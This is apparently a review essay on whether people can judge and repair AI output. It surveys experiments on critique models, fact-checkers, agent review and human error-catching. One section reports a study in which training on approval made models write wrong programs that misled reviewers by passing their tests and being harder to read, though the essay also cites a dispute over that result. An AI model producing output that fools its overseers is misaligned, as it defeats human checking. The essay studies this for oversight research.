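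Even the hit rate overstates how well participants caught the model's mistakes. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer during the chat, despite having guessed wrong beforehand. A participant could score a hit in those cases by simply believing the model. Another 12 hits were accidents, including four in which participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Those 40 are about a fifth of all the cases in which the guess was wrong. Some of the false alarms presumably have similar explanations, so it would be unfair to correct only the hit rate.

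Half of the participants had read arguments for both options before the chat. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, not significantly different from the model's 75 percent. Those who had read no arguments finished at 69 percent, significantly below the model. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved. In an exploratory analysis, however, the arguments helped on the quarter of the questions where the model's guess was wrong.

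The 2022 participants may have done better for reasons other than lucky questions. They had 100 assisted questions to practise on and saw the right answer after each, whereas the Prolific participants had four questions and no feedback. The model and the subjects also differed. Still, the comparison shows that a team using the same chat techniques can do worse than the model it is supposed to supervise. This is apparently common in work on AI advice. *Confirmation bias* cites a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, in which teams typically did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better than the people.

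### Combining answers without any checking

Keeping a team's members apart can show how much the team gains from different knowledge alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people without special expertise answered them unaided, and so did GPT-5-mini. For each question, a rule then chose the human or the AI answer based on each side's confidence, corrected for over- and underconfidence.

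Xu and colleagues left out one set of questions on which the model was almost always right. On the 952 test questions from the other eight sets, the model scored 68.9 percent, the majority vote of the human participants scored 49.9 percent, and the best of the rules scored 69.3 percent. That rule's gain over the model was 0.4 points, or about four questions, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

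There was little room for improvement because the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Even a rule that always picked the better answer would have been right on only about 78 percent. The model's confidence was also little help in finding the questions where the people were right and the model wrong, and on the deception questions it gave no information about whether the model was right.

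If human and AI errors had been independent, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5 percent of the questions. The actual share was 8.9 percent, so the two tended to fail on the same questions. Some of this overlap comes from mixing easy and hard sources. But if errors overlapped similarly on MMLU, the prediction of 75.6 percent for the 2022 experiment is too high, and the teams did something more useful than answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

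Xu and colleagues also had people work with the model on the questions where it was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 such test questions, participants' individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. A report based only on the final score might have described the team as outperforming both the people and the model alone.

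Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Given how many questions there were of each type, about two thirds of the overall gain came from people adopting right answers. Some of the remaining third may also have come from this, because the second suggestion could be right when the first was wrong. However, participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

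There are too few questions to be sure that the increases of 17.4 and 5.3 differ, even though only one of them is statistically significant. The result is still hard to read as evidence of better error-catching. The overall gain from the suggestions also shrinks to about three points when answers are decided by majority vote.

In another condition, the procedure hindered the overseer. The model split each question into subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model then wrote a final answer. The procedure produced no correct answers to the 17 deception questions in this test set, although the model had answered 14 of them correctly by itself. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model divided up the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and never raised the question of whether the AI in them was behaving deceptively. The final score of zero is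 therefore very weak evidence about the people's judgment, since nobody had asked them the relevant question.

### A document scored by what it contains

The experiments so far graded short answers. Zhou and colleagues graded whole requirements documents for 37 websites, scoring each document by the share of the user's hidden requirements it met. In the main runs, a language model played the user. Three models wrote documents under three conditions: working from the opening request alone, having an ordinary open-ended dialogue with the user, and using the researchers' own method of structured questions, described earlier.

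| Model | No interaction | Ordinary dialogue | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Structured questions gave the best document with every model. When a coding model built working websites from the documents, an AI grader found that the share of requirements met also rose, from 0.338 without interaction to 0.656 with structured questions.

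The user's contribution varied widely by model. Compared with no interaction, the structured questions raised the score by 0.189 with GPT-5 but by only 0.021 with Claude. Working from a one-sentence request with no user to consult, Claude wrote better documents (0.597) than Gemini did with the full method (0.554). Someone who saw only those two scores might wrongly conclude that Claude had been better supervised.

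With two of the three models, ordinary dialogue scored worse than no interaction. Claude's score fell from 0.597 to 0.565 and Gemini's from 0.464 to 0.359, even though the user had information about the website that the model lacked. In both cases the dialogue improved the product overview but made every other part of the document worse. Perhaps the conversation stayed general, and the models wrote documents around what had come up, leaving out standard features they would otherwise have included. However, the models ran inside commercial coding tools only in the no-interaction condition, which may have helped them there.

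The overall score for ordinary dialogue with GPT-5, 0.503, is also puzzling, because the scores for the five parts of the document average 0.569. The two figures can differ because the parts may contain different numbers of requirements, but they are almost identical in the other two GPT-5 conditions. If 0.569 is closer to the correct score, the new method improved on dialogue by about 18 percent with this model, rather than the reported 33 percent. The two scores that fell below the no-interaction score do so under either way of averaging.

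The model that played the simulated users had the complete hidden specification and was told to behave like a non-expert. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 for this role because Claude and GPT-5 did not stay in character and admit to not knowing or not caring. Its replies matched those of human annotators with the same specification in 67.7 percent of the cases on which the annotators agreed among themselves. Such a user has unusually clear requirements, so the experiment mainly measures how much of the specification reaches the document through the questions. Getting the specification across is valuable, because a model can't build what someone wants without finding out what it is, but it is different from noticing that a finished document is wrong.

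Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as the interaction went on. In one published exchange, the system offered three choices, each with a recommended option, and the non-expert accepted the recommendation for two of them. The non-expert may have considered those two recommendations or accepted them just to finish the form, but the document and its score would be the same either way.

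The researchers did use one reaction from the simulated users in training, rewarding the model that asks the questions for getting fewer "don't care" replies. The average document score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and reached 0.559 when they added rewards based on the hidden specification. The user gives a "don't care" reply before the document exists, so it shows that the question didn't matter to her and is not an assessment of the document.

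Nobody asked the users for such an assessment. Two people could each end up with a document that meets 67 percent of the requirements, but if asked, one could list most of what is missing while the other would call it complete. The first could send the document back for another round or stop a developer from building the wrong site. The second would approve it, and quite possibly also the document that scored 0.359.

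## How well do people judge free-form AI work, with and without help?

Other experiments leave the output unchanged and grade only the overseer's verdict. The form of the verdict affects the score. A reader who rejects a flawed program for a mistaken reason gets full marks if the verdict is a yes or no, but none if it is a list of errors.

### Finding flaws with a model's help

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries, each covering one topic in a longer text. In half of the reviews, the labeller also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the same model, some from labellers doing honest work, and some from labellers asked to include a flaw that was hard to spot.

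Labellers with help listed about 50 percent more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of major and critical flaws rose too. Labellers found flaws in 54 percent of the model's own summaries when working alone and in 78 percent with help. Their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale when they had help.

None of these figures shows that the labellers judged better. Someone who clicked on every suggestion would also produce a longer list and probably a lower rating. Saunders and colleagues recognised this and used the deliberately misleading summaries as a check, which gave much better evidence that the help worked. Whoever planted a flaw also wrote a description of it, which served as the reference. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without, give or take about five points each.

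The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71 percent of the criticisms made with help and 73 percent of those made without it. Labellers with help wrote more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The judges may have been too strict, because they were assessing criticisms of their own writing. The model's own summaries had no planted flaws to serve as a reference, so it remains unclear how much of the drop in their ratings was deserved. The labellers did not correct the summaries, although the paper has separate results on models revising their own.

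Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors and a specially trained model, CriticGPT, then wrote critiques of the altered programs. Graders compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, left out any serious problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems.

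CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did on their own, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported nonexistent problems more often. Longer critiques were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include a false claim. Similarly, an overseer who flags more outputs tends to raise both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate.

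In the team condition, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often kept its comments unchanged, often deleted some, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than those contractors wrote alone.

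The verdict that graders scored in this condition was therefore a program review written jointly by a person and a model. As with any jointly written work, it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the model's. The right model-alone baseline is CriticGPT's unedited critique, and compared with that, the contractors contributed mainly by removing false claims. If a contractor kept a correct comment about an insecure file path, we can't tell whether she understood the problem or just saw no reason to delete it. The same uncertainty applies to Saunders and colleagues' labellers, who made further edits to only 15 percent of the criticisms they adopted.

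Every program in these comparisons had a known bug, so the experiment couldn't show how often reviewers would wrongly call a correct program buggy. The count of invented problems is related but doesn't measure this, because a critique can include a false claim and still be right that the program has a bug.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they asked contractors to review the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of cases, the contractors decided that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6 percent. This comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24 percent seems to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem.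 There was also no check on the critiques other than the opinion of contractors who had just read them.

McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would train models with and without critic-assisted labels and compare the code those models produced. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would help. They also noted that it might not, because a critic could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that training could exploit.

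### The same reviewers and a different model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers no AI help and varied the model whose work they judged. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to review each program and could run it on their own test cases. Another 35 people, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-option question about a long passage, presented with the model's argument for that answer. Only the programming task had free-form solutions. Reviewers stated, in steps of 25 percent, how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as approval. They checked these verdicts against the answer key for the questions and a full set of tests (34 on average) for the programs.

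Each reviewer judged outputs from before and after training that rewarded a stand-in for human approval. For the passage questions, the stand-in was a reward model trained either on people's evaluations of similar arguments or on general preferences among chatbot answers. For programs, the stand-in was passing the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

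Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programs, and by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the questions, while correctness barely improved. The reviewers' verdicts got worse (all figures are percentages):

| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
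| Questions, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |

Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, which is $1-h$ in the notation used earlier, not the false-alarm rate $f$. On programs, the hit rate $h$ fell from 70.4 to 52.1 percent. They calculated it only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop can't come from the two versions failing on different tasks. With the task-specific reward, reviewers misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance.

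The reviewers tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers had to rely more on those tests.

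The cause of these changes is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Given this critique, the figures in the table aren't a good guide to what ordinary RLHF does, but they still show how the same people judged two sets of outputs, whatever made the sets differ.

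The debate-training experiment on mathematics problems suggested that an AI judge's verdict score depends on both the judge and the model being judged, and these figures extend that result to people. The students' hit rate fell by 18 points although the students themselves had not changed, and nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs. It would make little sense to call them "69 percent accurate at checking code" without saying which model wrote the code.

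Reviewers' verdict scores might also rise over several years because the reviewers improved or because the models started making more obvious mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A fair experiment therefore uses the same outputs when comparing overseers and the same overseers when comparing models. Using known bugs doesn't remove the problem, because the results also depend on where the bugs came from. Graders preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on McAleese and colleagues' inserted bugs, but only 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring errors.

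Wen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to fix a program. A reviewer who approves a broken program would presumably deliver it broken, but the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would have changed the programs they rejected.

### More research, and more confidence

People might do better with more than ten minutes to check a difficult program. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two options and came with a long answer by GPT-4. The researchers told participants that these answers were usually but not always right (75 percent were). As their verdict, participants gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and again after their research. A subject expert had verified the reference answer. Half of the participants also received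 six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

Final accuracy was 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without them, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer would have. In the first of two waves of participants, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse, but this difference disappeared in the second wave.

Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it on average, whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose less when it was wrong. Several wrote in their notes that they had looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and taken this as support, which may explain why they became surer of wrong answers. A lay person with 20 minutes to research a question on the law of evidence will probably find no contradiction whether or not the answer is right, so finding none should have changed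 their confidence very little. GPT-4's suggestions might have pointed them to a contradiction, but experts who reviewed the suggestions for the wrong answers thought that on average only 39 percent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Participants read a long text but judged only which option was right, so someone who believed a bad argument for the right option got full credit. The experiment doesn't show whether participants could have identified the faulty step in a wrong answer, let alone written a better answer.

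Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with help in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and their results indicate which kind is useful. Their raters checked individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the researchers reduced each rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate". They used labels from high-quality human raters as the reference. A separate AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave its own label with a confidence level.

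The checker judged 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters working alone judged 75.1 percent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the checker was correct only 60.5 percent of the time, less often than the raters. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences and showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output.

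Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations improved from 69.3 to 73.3 percent correct. These raters never saw the checker's own label. When it was right, 79.3 percent of their ratings were correct, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent, so accuracy did not fall, but the difference is too small to count as a gain.

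When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and labels, they were right about 86 percent of the time if the checker was right, but did significantly worse than raters with no help if it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A one-round debate between two versions of the checker's output avoided the harm but didn't help either.

Unlike a label, a quotation gives a person evidence she can judge for herself, as in Bowman and colleagues' reading task. It may be useful even when the checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In *Confirmation bias*, participants read GPT-4's conclusion and argument before they looked at any other evidence.

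The benefit disappeared in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the display with reasoning, labels and confidence now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. So help that benefits new raters may become useless or harmful as they gain experience.

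Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by letting the checker decide the sentences it was confident about and taking a majority vote of raters with quotations on the rest. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters had no help and 87.7 percent for the checker alone. The system is useful, but people judged only about 15 percent of the sentences, so the 91.3 percent is weak evidence of how well they can oversee a model. The experiment also didn't measure how good the full answers were. An answer can leave out something vital even if every sentence in it is accurate, and nobody rewrote the inaccurate sentences.

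An assistant that cites its sources also helped reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They judged whether court filings met each legal requirement on a list, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant. The improvement came from more correct rejections in one category of error and more correct acceptances in another, so the reviewers hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient. But the filings weren't AI output, and their errors hadn't been selected by a training process for getting past a reviewer. The result is evidence that this kind of help can improve checking, but not that people can check the work of a model trained to win their approval.

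### Right about the flaw's existence, wrong about the flaw

A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck or for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, in which experts had confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it. This makes it possible to score two things, whether a judge can tell sound solutions from flawed ones and whether she can identify the actual error. They tested several AI models, and for some of the data they also had human experts do the same tasks:

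| Material | Sound or flawed (F1): human experts | Best model | Error identified (percent): human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34 | 80 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60 | 77 |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but the wrong error | – | – | 26 | 40 |
| Surgery answers, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85 | 82 |

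F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here combines the share of sound items that a judge recognises as sound with the share of items she calls sound that really are. Its scale differs from that of the percentages, so readers can't subtract one column from another. The kinds of experts also differ between rows. The medical exam figures come from a single clinician, and the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three.

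Models that are about equally good at judging whether a solution is sound can differ in how well they identify errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Someone choosing a model to assist human reviewers would have considered the three about equal if they had looked only at yes-or-no verdicts.

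The third row of the table covers arguments that correctly classify a program as sound or flawed but misdescribe its errors. Human experts found what was wrong with these arguments only about a quarter of the time. This is a bad sign for any method that has a model explain its verdict to a person. People may well accept a wrong explanation when it comes with a correct verdict, and any repair they then request will be the wrong one.

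The percentages are approximate. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, so the reference is uncertain. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and its decisions may have depended on the style of the descriptions. Many of the flaws were artificial, written on request by experts or models, though those in the medical exam answers were real model mistakes. The datasets contain fixed solutions that no one revises, so they don't test whether a judge who identifies the error could produce a correct solution.

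### Reviewing the work of agents

Much of the AI work that people now review comes from agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and hand over a result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 51 percent of about 200 respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55 percent had difficulty with changes that were large or spread over several files. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents produce. These are the developers' own impressions, and the survey didn't compare their verdicts with a reference.

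*Looks Fine to Me* did have a reference, since the researchers had planted the hidden defects. Participants could edit the code, and the main outcome was whether a defect was gone when they submitted the task. They resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. A participant who noticed a defect but couldn't fix it counts as a failure, so the figure reflects both judgment and repair skill.

The participants' confidence ratings are closer to a verdict, though they concern the code participants handed in rather than the agent's first version. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had dealt with one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks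 where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Seeing the agent fail may have briefly helped participants deal with hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution had come between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

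Confidence was more informative in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, where people who were highly confident after reading both sides were more often right. The debate had given them an argument against each option, whereas the coding agent's work came with a passed check, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functionality.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve what reviewers see when they check an agent that browses the web to answer questions and records its steps. In one study, 12 people used different summaries of the agent's work on finished tasks to judge whether its answers were correct. Participants caught the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements and how the agent had interpreted them, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted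 a wrong answer often defended it by pointing out that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another 12 people. These participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. This is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

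An earlier study in the same paper followed 12 people who worked with the agent while it ran. Participants changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on. One noticed an error in a list of recipes but thought it acceptable, and some revised the plan after seeing what the agent had presented as its final answer. The researchers adjusted their criteria accordingly and scored the results before and after a revision separately, which was sensible for an exploratory study. But because people can change their minds, a reviewer who approves work that misses the original request may have overlooked the problem or may have decided that she no longer minds. A fixed answer key would record both as the same mistake.

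## Does being able to judge an output mean being able to repair it?

A reviewer who rejects a flawed program still has to locate the fault, work out why it is a fault, and change the code without breaking something else before anyone can use the program. In the earlier example of the medical summary, these are almost a single step, because whoever checks the figure against the report sees that 30 should be 13 and can type the right number. With a 200-line program, she can be certain that the output is wrong and have no idea which line causes the error. In the toy model, the hit rate $h$ covers only detection, and the repair rate $r$ combines all the later steps.

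### Programmers who know there is a fault

Two of the researchers behind the study of misleading programs also studied how to help people repair programs. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 Python programmers to fix GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve practice problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones.

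The help was a version of the same program rewritten as functions that each handle one subtask. The rewrite was not meant to fix anything. The researchers checked that it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, and used the original if it repeatedly failed this check, so any improvement had to come from the programmer.

Some ways of splitting a program help more than others. To compare them, the researchers defined the "assistive value" of a split program $A_d$ as its quality added up over the time a person spends repairing it:

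$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d^t$ is the program after $t$ minutes of work, and eval is the share of test cases it passes. Suppose a program passes 40 percent of its tests at the start, and two people each get it to 100 percent within a 40-minute window, one after 10 minutes and the other after 30. The first scores $0.4 \times 10 + 1 \times 30 = 34$ and the second $0.4 \times 30 + 1 \times 10 = 22$, although their finished programs are equally good. The measure is the artifact's score summed over time. Understanding what is wrong does not raise the score until the code passes more tests, and a lucky edit counts as much as an informed one that passes the same tests.

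GPT-4 then learned to criticise, rewrite and rank new splits using five pairs of better and worse ones, with programmers' comments on what had helped or hindered them. Over 177 hours of human work, the resulting splits raised the share of programs that people repaired completely from 30.0 to 63.3 percent for non-experts and from 56.7 to 90 percent for experts, which is ten more of the 30 test problems for each group. Non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass an average of 68 percent of the tests. The new splits helped very little on easy problems.

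These are large gains in repair, but the paper reports no separate human verdicts. The researchers removed every problem that GPT-4 solved correctly, the instructions told participants to debug, and the online system showed them how their code scored on the tests. In the toy model's terms, $p$ is 0 and $h$ is 1, so the artifact score is $r$. We can't tell whether the same programmers would have noticed the faults without being told. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

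Programmers looked at two ways of splitting a program into parts, without repairing either, and predicted which would help more with repair. Their majority choice matched the measured assistive value 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples from real repairs, matched it 78.1 percent of the time. People's opinions of an oversight aid may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how much it helps them.

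### The same help given to a model

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess and repair its own programs, on two sets of competition problems called APPS and CodeContests. This time they report both scores (all figures are percentages):

| Problems | Version of the program | Discrimination accuracy | Fully correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Original | 10.2 | 18.3 |
| APPS | Split into subtasks | 42.9 | 21.7 |
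| CodeContests | Original | 26.7 | 6.3 |
| CodeContests | Split into subtasks | 62.5 | 12.5 |

Discrimination accuracy rose by more than 30 points on both sets, while repair improved by only 3 to 6 points. But the paper never defines discrimination accuracy, and the low starting values are hard to believe if it means the share of all verdicts that were right. About 18 percent of the APPS programs were correct before any repair, so GPT-4 would have had to score below the 18 percent that a judge would get by approving every program.

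The two APPS figures are more likely to be hit rates. GPT-4 had solved 22 of the 120 APPS problems, leaving 98 flawed programs, and the two figures are exactly 10 and 42 out of 98. Most of the paper's other APPS figures also fit this reading, though the CodeContests ones fit less neatly. If this is right, GPT-4 approved nine tenths of its own flawed programs at first and more than half of them even with help. We also don't know whether GPT-4 became a better judge, because without a false-alarm rate, the rise might partly reflect a greater tendency to reject any program, flawed or not.

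Few of the extra detections became working programs. The number of fully correct programs rose by about four out of 120 on APPS and six out of 96 on CodeContests. If GPT-4 edited only the programs it flagged, which the paper does not specify, it made roughly one net repair for every ten flags. People with the same help fixed 19 programs out of 30 or more, but they knew that every program was broken and could keep submitting attempts for half an hour or longer.

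### Models that can fix what they cannot find

Other experiments found the opposite gap. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that change places. They asked five models to name the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9 percent correct.

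The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it generate a different step at that point and continue from there. On the object-tracking puzzles, 43.9 percent of the wrong answers became right. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a mistake, and reworking these turned 6.7 percent of the right answers into wrong ones. Whether the procedure helps overall depends on $p$, as in the toy model. By the paper's arithmetic, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 percent, but lower it from 99 to 92.8 percent.

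The claim that models "can correct" their errors is generous, though. Even when models were given the true location of the error, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, and more than three quarters did on three of the five tasks. Sending PaLM 2 back to a random step also corrected 20.4 percent of the wrong object-tracking answers, so some of the benefit comes from having a second try.

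These were 2023 models, but similar gaps have turned up since. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), language models do very well on math word problems but struggle to locate the error in a student's solution, even when given a reference solution. Such a model could replace a wrong answer by solving the problem itself, without diagnosing the student's mistake.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tests models on science exam questions with text and images. On average, models detected errors in 52.9 percent of cases but corrected only 8 percent of the errors they detected. GPT-5 had the lowest detection score, 21.9 percent, but the highest correction score, 20.8 percent, so ranking reviewers by their verdicts alone would have put the model with the best correction score last.

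A model can also detect an error without being able to locate it. On the visual puzzles in *PRISM-Bench* (2025), models could often tell that a chain of reasoning contained an error but not where it began. They tended to blame a later step, where the inconsistency was obvious, and overlook the small visual detail that an earlier step had left out. A reviser who trusts such a diagnosis will correct the later step but not the omission that caused the error.

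Some models fix nearly every error they are told about, while others fix almost none. An experiment on chemistry and materials science suggests that much depends on what information comes with the warning. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a verifier checked a model's statements about quantities such as molecular formulas and formation energies. When it flagged an error, it also supplied the correct reference fact, and the model repaired 80 to 97 percent of the flagged errors. For formation energies, the verifier caught only 19 percent of errors, so the error rate fell only from 31 to 24 percent.

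The researchers then added a second detector, which flagged statements on which the model's repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose to about 95 percent wherever they could extract the values, but the error rate stayed flat or got slightly worse. The second detector's flags didn't include a fact, so the model had nothing to base a repair on. The same model could thus have a high $r$ or a very low one, depending on whether the flags came with a fact. A human reviewer is in a similar position if her assistant tells her only that a paragraph looks doubtful and doesn't quote the line in the source that contradicts it.

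### Putting the flaw into words

A critique is supposed to explain what is wrong with an output, which a bare flag does not do. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped labellers find flaws in summaries. They also tested whether a model can put into words every flaw it can detect. They compared a model's ability to generate answers, to tell good answers from bad ones, and to critique them. To put these abilities on one scale, they measured each by the quality of the answer it leads to.

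Generation is measured by the average quality of the model's answers. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person then judges how severe and how valid each critique is, and the answer with the less damaging critique is kept. If discrimination leads to better answers than critiquing does, the model can apparently recognise flaws that it can't explain convincingly to a person.

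Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries, and larger models did not close it. They took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't articulate. A less interesting explanation they offered is that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have flaws, without noticing any flaw in the summary at hand. The comparison also favours critiquing in one way, because the person filters out the bad critiques.

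A critique's usefulness for repair can vary greatly between tasks, as two of four artificial tasks with mixed results show. Critiquing beat discrimination on the addition task, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one, so a valid critique is already the repair. Discrimination beat critiquing on a logic task called 3-SAT, where the answer makes each of several variables true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique in this task names a clause that fails. Anyone can easily confirm the failure, but changing a variable to satisfy that clause may break three others, so even a perfectly located and explained flaw can leave nearly all of the repair still to do.

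The same team had models revise their own summaries with or without a critique. The larger models' revisions were better than their first attempts, while the smallest models gained nothing. Critiques improved on direct revision only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. But a model seemed to do better still when it wrote eight direct revisions and kept the best. An improved summary is therefore weak evidence that the model identified a flaw in the old one. The models could also choose to keep the original, which hid some of the damage done by revising. When the researchers forced them to use the revision, the small models did exceptionally badly with critiques.

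### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Several groups have since made the revision itself the test of a critique. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, began with an older benchmark that counts a critique as good if its yes-or-no verdict is right. They had people rate the critiques themselves:

| Critique (percent of all) | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3 | 14.6 |
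| Low quality | 26.0 | 4.1 |

Raters approved of 68 percent of the critiques with a right verdict, but 78 percent of those with a wrong one. In this sample, a right verdict did not indicate a better critique.

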